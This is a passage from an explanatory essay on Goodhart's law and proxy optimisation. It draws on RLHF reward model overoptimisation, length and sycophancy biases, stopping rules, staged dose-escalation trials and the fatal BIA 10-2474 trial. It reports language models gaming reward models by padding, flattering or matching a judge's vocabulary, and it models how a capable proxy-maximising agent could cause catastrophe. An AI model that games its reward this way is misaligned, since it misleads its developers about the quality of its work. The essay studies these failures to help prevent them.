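extra units of gold. With equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the whole curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to regressional failure. They expect that the fall, represented by β, comes mainly from extremal failure, as optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. They did not think the models in the experiment were powerful enough for adversarial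 failure.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that causal failure will look much like regressional failure, because variation in a feature that is unrelated to quality acts as noise when someone selects on that feature. The paper uses answer length as an example of both extremal and causal failure. Longer answers may be better only up to a point, which would lead to extremal failure, or length may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, which would lead to causal failure.

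True quality can also rise and then fall under stronger selection without any bend in its relation to the proxy or any common cause. Suppose a proxy equals true quality, except that a scoring glitch gives one answer in a thousand, good or bad, a huge bonus. With quality measured in standard deviations above average, the top-scoring of 10 answers averages 1.5 and the top-scoring of 100 averages 2.3. But the top-scoring of 1,000 averages only 1.4, because it is usually a glitched answer of ordinary quality.

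| Gold score as the proxy rises | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|
| Rises more slowly than the proxy | Ordinary noise; a feature that shares a common cause with quality; a real effect with diminishing returns |
| Levels off | A real effect with a plateau; training that pushes a feature with no effect |
| Falls, but not below its starting level | A real effect that reverses; a feature that does harm at every value, hidden by a common cause; rare large errors unrelated to quality |
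| Falls below its starting level | A real effect that reverses; a feature that does harm at every value, hidden by a common cause |

The harmful feature is consistent with a rise followed by a fall because a reward model scores many features at once, and training may exploit the useful ones first and the harmful one later.

Errors unrelated to quality are missing from the last row because they can't make the answers selected from a fixed model worse, on average, than its answers before selection. When the error is independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to get a high score as a worse one. A fall in average quality below the starting level shows that the proxy's errors are related to quality, but a developer would still have to change individual features to find out how.

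### Rare but very large errors

The glitch is an extreme case of a heavy-tailed error, one whose large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied whether a proxy equal to the goal plus an independent error stays correlated with the goal among the cases with the highest proxy values. With normal errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation can become negative, so selecting harder makes the outcome worse.

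Their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors implies that selecting fewer than the top 14% of cases may be counterproductive, even if proxy and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their approximation suggests no trouble until selection is narrowed to about the top 2 in 100 billion.

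*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. It calls a failure benign if the correlation fades among the top cases but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays short of its maximum, and strong if the goal sinks to its minimum. When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more, the failure is benign even if the two are correlated. For a goal with variance a, an error with variance b and a covariance of c between them, the average goal among cases with a proxy above a high threshold m is approximately

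m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

In the paper's other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal's value is low. As the proxy rises, the goal's value falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a developer who knew only how heavy the tail was could not predict how bad the failure would be.

Heavy tails also weaken the common safeguard of limiting KL during training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an earlier result by Kwa and colleagues, "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the average proxy score can grow without limit while KL stays arbitrarily small. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x². Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A model trained to give such answers once in every thousand has a KL of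 only 0.02, about a tenth of that for best-of-2. Its average score rises by about 2,000, because answers that score above a million average two million, but the other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before.

The paper shows that limiting a different distance, the Rényi divergence, prevents this for a broad class of error distributions. The Rényi divergence penalises large increases in the probability of very rare answers more heavily. Limiting it caps how far the proxy score can rise, but the proxy can still be a poor guide to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also calls for empirical studies of how heavy the tails of real reward models are.

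### Choosing long answers and training for length

Answer length can be a good proxy for selecting among answers but a poor one for training, like M in world C of the constructed example. Suppose a model's answers to a question contain 5 useful facts on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Each fact takes 20 words, and padding varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 words. Length then has a standard deviation of about 45 words, and each extra word is associated with 0.04 more facts on average. The longest of four answers is, on average, about 46 words longer than the mean and contains about 1.8 more facts.

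If a developer instead trains the model to write 46 more words, the model may learn to include more facts, which would improve its answers, or to add padding, which would not. Both get the same reward for length, and padding is easier to produce.

Choosing longer answers works here only because answers to the same question differ in how many facts they contain. In other cases the question itself may be the common cause, because some topics invite answers that are both longer and better. Choosing the longest answer in best-of-n sampling would then gain nothing, because all n candidates respond to the same question. A skipper who chooses among days with the same atmospheric pressure has the same problem. Gao and colleagues' description of causal failure, as selecting longer answers that are no better, fits the case where the question is the common cause. It also fits training that adds padding,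 but not the example with the facts.

In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe three causal structures that can make a proxy diverge from a goal: a common cause, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. They conclude that a model trained without regard to the underlying structure can end up misaligned with the goal.

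Gao and colleagues also considered retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. Under their formula, spreading the training over k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k but leaves the α term unchanged. If causal failure belongs with regressional failure in α, fresh comparisons shouldn't fix it, but that seems too pessimistic for padding. People who compare padded answers with concise ones would supply the evidence that the original comparisons lacked, and a reward model trained on their choices could learn that the extra words add nothing.

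### Changing length while holding content fixed

Researchers can test whether a reward model responds to length itself by changing an answer's length and nothing else. Comparing the average scores of naturally long and short answers would mix the effect of length with the effects of everything correlated with it.

A language model can do the editing, but it often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever change they ask for. They correct for this by rewriting each answer twice. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for length and 0.5 for clean spelling, and the original answer is short and full of errors. The long rewrite is also clean, so it scores 1.5 points more than the original, which overstates the effect of length. A second rewrite makes the answer short again but keeps the spelling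 clean. The two rewrites differ by 1 point, which is the true effect of length.

The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score is additive. The first assumption is plausible for typing errors but less plausible for changes in content. A rewriter may drop facts when it shortens an answer and add facts when it lengthens one.

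Content is easier to hold fixed in mathematics, because a researcher can check whether the answer is still correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives reward models concise correct answers, wrong answers and wordy correct answers, which average 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would rank both kinds of correct answer above the wrong ones. *CoLD* (2025) applies similar reasoning to reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Its causal diagram shows correctness and length affecting the score separately, and its method subtracts the estimated effect of length.

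These experiments measure how length affects the reward model's score. Finding out whether length makes an answer better for readers requires people to judge the edited answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with human preferences and trains the models on pairs of answers edited to teach them not to reward particular features. This training reduced miscalibration, a measure of disagreement with human preferences, by 22.8% for vague answers and 17.1% for jargon, but only 3.4% for length.

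The disagreement increased for two other features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structured formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). The untrained reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, so pushing them further from sycophancy took them further from human preferences. That may be an improvement if people are wrong to like flattery, but it counts as an error here because human preferences are the goal.

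There is less evidence that such corrections lead to better answers. *reWordBench* (2025) tests a reward model trained to score answers more consistently when their wording changes. The researchers compared only answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (words or parts of words), so that length would not explain the new model's advantage. A language model acting as judge preferred the answers obtained with the new reward model in 58% and 57% of cases under best-of-n, and in 52% under a training method. Each figure is based on only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 6 percentage points and the training result is indistinguishable from a tie. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results in reinforcement learning from causally adjusted reward models than from an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

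### A length penalty that changed something else

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can simply subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small language model, using the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They trained the model four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

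The penalty therefore also affected quality by a path other than length, much as torcetrapib raised blood pressure as well as HDL. Dropping caveats shortens an answer and could explain the added confidence, although the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. Lamparth and colleagues describe the problem as optimisation pressure moving from length to another feature that the reward model favours. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures biases linked to other candidate features, such as the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question.

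Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer, because the trained model will write different answers. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model from at least two different starting models, then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

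### Errors close to the starting point

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that a proxy can be badly wrong even close to the original model, so making only small changes to the model may not avoid all these problems. Wahi compares three ways of optimising a system: training its weights (the numbers inside the network), selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt (the standing instructions it receives with every task). The paper's main illustration is a made-up model with only five possible answers.

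| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Average true quality starts at 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at n = 8, before it falls towards 0.10 as answer e is selected more often. Under proxy B, it drops to 0.18 at n = 2 and 0.05 at n = 4. The KL divergence from the original model is less than 0.2 at n = 2, so staying close to that model would not have prevented this drop.

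Wahi modeled weight training as a flexible adjustment of the five probabilities and prompt changes as a more restricted one. Under proxy A, the flexible method raised quality to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while the restricted method ended at a quality of 0.60 because it could not concentrate entirely on answer e. Under proxy B, the restricted method ended at a quality of 0.04. The restriction gave protection under proxy A because that proxy's error was far from the starting probabilities, but it did not under proxy B, whose error was close to them.

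The example shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The paper reports no new experiments with language models, but it describes one real case from Wahi's earlier work on a system that looks for defects. A revised prompt used the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred, and the share of explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

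People rating ordinary answers would quickly notice that proxy B is faulty, because half of those answers have a high score and no value. They could easily miss the worst fault in proxy A, because a random sample of 50 answers has about a 78% chance of not including answer e.

### Predicting the gain from repeated human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use such ratings to forecast how much mild optimisation will help before anyone carries it out. Their method, PACE, starts with a set of existing items, such as summaries, that have proxy scores and at least two human ratings each. It predicts the gain in human-rated quality as

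gain = A√KL + B × KL

This expression has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, but PACE estimates A and B from the ratings instead of fitting them to the results of optimisation. A is √2 times the covariance of quality and proxy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. B corrects for curvature. When A is positive and B is negative, the gain begins to level off.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each data set and tested the forecast on the other 70%. They repeated this with 50 random splits. They simulated optimisation by giving more weight to items with higher proxy scores, up to a KL of 0.10. Each row below uses its own rating scale, so errors can be compared only within a row.

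| Items and proxy | Average gain at KL = 0.10 | Average error of PACE | Average error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater as proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, one human rater as proxy | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, one human rater as proxy | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The errors are about 4% to 17% of the gain, which is good for a forecast from a modest number of ratings. Some more flexible methods did about as well. The main weakness is the narrow range, which usually excludes even best-of-2. Only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n results that Choi and colleagues examined had a KL of 0.10 or less.

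Choi and colleagues also trained a language model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, using a second reward model in place of human raters. They estimated the gain by reweighting a fixed set of answers according to how much more likely training had made each one, rather than by having newly written answers rated. The estimated gain was 0.021, about half of what simple reweighting would have achieved at the same KL. PACE's average error was 0.017, not much better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that part of this small advantage came from errors that happened to cancel.

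The paper includes a guide to the likely sources of a poor or uncertain forecast:

| Observed pattern | Likely source | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors and unstable estimates of A and B | Too much noise in the estimates | Collect more ratings |
| Estimates from other data fail, but local ones work | The items differ from those used for calibration | Treat the old estimates only as a starting point |
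| Accurate gains but the wrong sign for curvature | Curvature close to zero | Report its size as well as its sign |
| Proxy and people rank items differently, especially at the top | A mismatch between the proxy and human judgement | Check the proxy's rankings before optimising |
| A few items carry most of the weight, or the scores hardly vary after reweighting | The formula has broken down over this range | Use a narrower range or collect evidence at the top |
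| The interval for B includes zero | Weak or unstable curvature | Report forecasts with and without B |
| The planned method lies outside the tested range | Selection that is too strong or moves in large jumps | Optimise less, test the method directly or make no forecast |

The guide covers a relation that breaks down over a wider range, but it has no entry for a proxy that merely shares a common cause with quality. PACE could not detect such a proxy, because it reweights existing items, which is a form of selection. In worlds A and C of the constructed example, PACE's A is √2 and its B is zero, so it forecasts a gain of 0.45 at a KL of 0.10. This is correct in both worlds if someone selects people with a higher M, but raising everyone's M by 0.45 would produce a gain of 0.45 in world A and none in world C. Similarly, ratings of a model's natural answers can forecast the benefit of choosing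 longer ones, but a developer who wants to train for length needs ratings of answers written by the trained model.

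## How far to push a lever that has passed its tests

Once a trial at moderate values has shown that a lever works, a planner has to decide how much further to push it. For a rough calculation using the three constructed worlds, suppose the planner assigns probability 0.5 to world A, where M works at every value; 0.2 to world B, where its effect reverses above 8; and 0.3 to world C, where it has no effect. M starts at 5, pushing it costs nothing, and all trials stay at or below M = 8.

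| | World A | World B | World C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Change in mean G if M goes to 8 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Change in mean G if M goes to 12 | +7 | −9 | 0 | 1.7 |

Stopping at 8 is already the better choice. Suppose a small trial then rules out world C. The probability of A rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and that of B to 0.29. The expected gain becomes 3.0 for stopping at 8 and about 2.4 for going to 12. Both are higher than before, but the chance that going to 12 does harm has also risen, from 0.20 to 0.29. It rose even though the trial found nothing bad, because the trial eliminated the world in which M did nothing and going to 12 would have been harmless.

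If b is the chance of a bend, given that M is a real lever, going to 12 beats stopping at 8 only when

7(1 − b) − 9b > 3

which means that b must be below one quarter. Here b is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, both before and after the trial, and no trial at or below 8 can change it. The planner's estimate of b has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the mechanism or experience with similar levers.

The one-quarter limit also depends on how much G could fall if there is a bend. If G levelled off above 8, going to 12 would never be worse than stopping. If going to 12 could lower G by 93 instead of 9, the chance of a bend would have to be below 4% to justify going that far.

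Passing a test at moderate values therefore rules out the mistake that wastes effort and leaves the one that can do damage. (A false lever can also do damage if the means of pushing it are harmful, as with torcetrapib.)

Someone who learns that a lever is false should therefore drop it, while someone with a real lever should keep using it within its tested range. Kidney doctors do this when they aim for 10 to 12 g/dL of haemoglobin. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that caution can deal with over-optimisation but helps less with causal mistakes. A planner who tries to keep side effects small has to predict them with the same mistaken causal model. If he doesn't know that crop-eating birds also eat pests, killing the birds looks to him like a low-impact policy.

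### Pushing in stages

Staying at M = 8 gives up a possible gain of 4 units. The planner can try to get that gain with less risk by pushing in stages. He raises the proxy by a limited step, measures the goal itself, and continues only if the goal has improved. If it has fallen, he goes back. He also needs a comparison group that he doesn't push, since the goal may change for other reasons.

In the example, he might move ten people from M = 8 to M = 8.5. Their G should average 8.5 in world A and 6.5 in world B, a difference about six times the standard error of the average. He can then go on to 12 in world A and return to 8 in world B. Apart from the small loss during the test, the expected gain is

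0.71 × 7 + 0.29 × 3 ≈ 5.9

or nearly twice the gain from stopping at 8. The example makes this easy, because the only possible bend is at 8. A real bend could come anywhere, so he would have to measure G again after each step. He must also notice the fall in time and be able to undo it.

Undoing a push can be difficult even in a computer. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds. In each round they collected new preferences between the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised against it again. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. In the first round, the larger model's score fell below zero when training moved the language model far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first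 three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues got these results by returning to the original model at the start of every round. When they instead continued from the latest model, it failed to recover from early overoptimisation even though the reward model was retrained, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They also pushed hard in each round and then corrected the proxy, whereas the planner's method is to stop at the first sign of a fall.

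### When to stop if the goal is expensive to measure

Measuring the goal after every step may be impractical. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derived a stopping rule that uses only the proxy and a limit on how far it can differ from the goal.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. The possible policies, plotted with these frequencies as coordinates, form a solid with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the goal are two directions separated by an angle.

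For example, a man is walking in a room, and the proxy rises by 2 points for each metre he goes north and by 1 for each metre he goes east. The goal also rises by 2 points for each metre north, but it falls by 1 for each metre east. He walks in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which is 2 metres north for every metre east, so each such stretch adds 5 points to the proxy and 3 to the goal. When he reaches the north wall, he can raise the proxy only by going east, and each metre adds 1 point to the proxy and takes 1 from the goal.

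Both scores are linear throughout the room. The goal starts to fall because the wall blocks the movements that raised both scores. In a real task, training meets many such walls, and each one forces a change of direction that may start to lower the goal. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy gains less and less per unit of distance along the steepest path, which makes a fall in the goal more likely as training goes on.

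Their rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × size of the proxy's reward vector

where θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the goal. The size of the reward vector is the gain per unit of distance when no wall is in the way. In the room, the angle is about 53 degrees and its sine is 0.8. The walker gains √5 ≈ 2.24 proxy points per metre on the open floor, so he should stop when the gain drops below 0.8 × 2.24 ≈ 1.79. At the wall it drops to 1.

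If the true angle is no larger than θ, the goal never falls before the stopping point. Beyond that point, it would fall for at least one of the goals that θ allows. When the proxy shows diminishing gains, as it does on the steepest path, the rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst-case result. Without diminishing gains, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a fall. If θ is smaller than the true angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

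The rule is pessimistic. If the goal were instead worth 2.2 points per metre east and 0.4 per metre north, it would lie at the same angle from the proxy, but on the other side. That goal would have kept rising along the wall, but the walker would still have stopped under the rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial tasks, such as crossing a grid, with proxies at various angles from the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of task. The average loss was largest in grids where the agent could slip off a cliff. In randomly generated tasks, the average loss was about 10% and the median was close to zero. Since most of the experiments had no fall to prevent, this is a large loss to accept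 unless a fall would do serious harm.

The planner still needs a value for θ, which can't be estimated from the proxy alone. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional measurements of the true reward, which means pushing the lever in stages. When the rule would stop training, training pauses while someone measures the true reward, improves the proxy and calculates a smaller θ. Training then continues. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided that the measurements eventually make θ small enough. In practice, the procedure helps by showing when a measurement is worth the effort.

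### Harm that appears late

Early drug trials routinely raise the dose in stages. Investigators give a few patients a low dose, watch for severe side effects and give the next group more. In cancer trials they have usually watched only the first cycle of treatment, often about four weeks, before deciding on the next dose. Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*, cite a review of 445 patients in 36 such trials. The review found that 57% of the severe side effects occurred after the first cycle.

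Some harms take much longer to appear. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* reports on 576 melanoma patients given the drug nivolumab. Skin problems typically began after 5 weeks and kidney problems after 15. Investigators who raised the dose every four weeks would have raised it three times by week 15.

Waiting longer can make a trial very slow. Barnett and colleagues consider a design with up to ten groups of three patients, each followed for three six-week cycles. Waiting for each group to finish before starting the next would take 180 weeks. Starting a new group every six weeks would take 72, but investigators would have to choose doses before they had complete results from the earlier groups.

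One method gives partial weight to a patient whose follow-up is incomplete. Someone who has finished one of three cycles without a severe side effect counts as roughly a third of a safe result, while a severe side effect counts in full as soon as it occurs. This overstates safety if most harm comes in later cycles. Another method estimates the risk in each cycle separately. Barnett and colleagues simulated eight methods and found that this one and a modified version of the partial-weight method were the most promising.

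These designs largely answer the objection when the harm appears during follow-up, but not when it takes longer to appear than anyone is prepared to wait. In the constructed example, suppose that the fall in G became visible only after M had reached 12 and that nobody could reverse it. Raising M in stages would then have the same expected gain as going straight to 12, about 2.4, and stopping at 8 would be better.

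### A break between two steps

Small steps protect people only if the goal can't fall very far within one step. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a rule for choosing the step size when some settings could damage a machine or hurt a patient. The planner sets a floor below which the goal must not fall. He also needs a limit on how steeply the goal can change and a limit on the measurement error. The largest safe step is then

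(measured goal − error limit − floor) / slope limit

Suppose the floor in the constructed example is 5, the error limit is 0.5 and the slope limit is 3. At M = 8 the measured goal is 8, so the planner may raise M by (8 − 5 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. After that step, G would average 5.5 in world B, and the planner could go no further. In world A, G would average 8.83, and the planner could raise M by another 1.1.

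The goal never falls below the floor if both limits are correct. But a planner who took the slope limit from the tested range, as was done for the bounds on river flow, would use 1 instead of 3. The rule would then allow a step of 2.5, to M = 10.5, where G averages only 0.5 in world B.

According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (2025)*, people don't know the slope and error limits in practice. Estimating the slope limit is about as hard as estimating the more abstract measure of smoothness that earlier methods needed. When Fiedler and colleagues gave one of those earlier methods too low a value for that measure, 1,338 of 10,000 simulated runs tried an unsafe setting, compared with none when the value was correct. The method was supposed to keep such failures to 1%. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control (2025)* concludes that nobody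 can currently ensure the safety of methods that depend on knowing the smoothness measure. If the goal drops suddenly at some setting, no slope limit is high enough.

Pushing a lever in stages can still fail badly, as a drug trial in Rennes, France, showed in January 2016. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like substances, and its makers hoped it would relieve pain. *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports that volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and repeated daily doses of 20 mg, without serious harm. Six volunteers then went to hospital after five or six daily doses of 50 mg. One died, and two others had serious neurological damage.

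Duration clearly mattered as well as dose, since a single dose of 100 mg had caused no serious harm. The tested range therefore depended on how long people took the drug. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes a possible threshold effect that investigators had not anticipated from their data.

There were still some warning signs. The *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which the French medicines agency ANSM commissioned, found that the drug's effect on FAAH went from almost nothing to almost complete over an unusually narrow range of concentrations. In the volunteers, 0.25 mg blocked about half of the enzyme's activity and 5 mg blocked nearly all of it. A dose of 50 mg was ten times what was needed to bring the proxy close to its maximum, so further benefit through FAAH was unlikely.

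The higher doses could still act on other targets. In laboratory tests, the drug began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar drug from Pfizer. The 50 mg dose was 200 times the dose that half-blocked FAAH. Doses and laboratory concentrations aren't directly comparable, but the figures make it plausible that the 50 mg dose affected other enzymes. *Beyond Body Weight*, a later review, also attributes the injuries to such effects.

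CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial* quotes the committee as calling the last increases in dose "too abrupt". Smaller steps might have revealed milder symptoms first, and treating fewer people at each new dose would have limited the number exposed. Stopping once the drug had blocked nearly all the FAAH would probably have prevented the injuries. But none of these precautions removes the objection in general. If harm begins suddenly, somebody still has to take the first harmful step, and the earlier steps may give no warning of it.

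### Optimisers that skip the moderate values

The planner has assumed so far that he controls the size of each step, but a powerful optimiser may go directly to an extreme setting. For instance, a developer using best-of-n sampling who goes from 10 candidates to 1,000 may start selecting rare answers that benefit from a scoring glitch, without first seeing a gradual decline.

*Take Goodhart Seriously (2025)* applies the argument about heavy-tailed errors to training. An optimiser that jumps to the highest proxy value is likely to land where those errors are largest.

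*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* gives a mathematical model of this concern, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The paper also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. This supports limiting the agent's capabilities, but a developer would still have to find a suitable proxy and a safe limit.

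With such limits, a developer may again be able to push the lever in stages. The developer can restrict the number of candidates or the available actions, measure the goal, and relax the restriction a little at a time. This answers the objection if the developer can enforce the restriction and change it in small steps. The objection still holds if the developer controls only the target and the optimiser can reach it by any means, because there are no intermediate stages at which to stop.

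Capping the proxy's value is also not enough on its own, since a language model can reach even a tested length by padding. The developer therefore has to restrict how the optimiser reaches that value too, and measure the goal again whenever the optimiser finds a new method.
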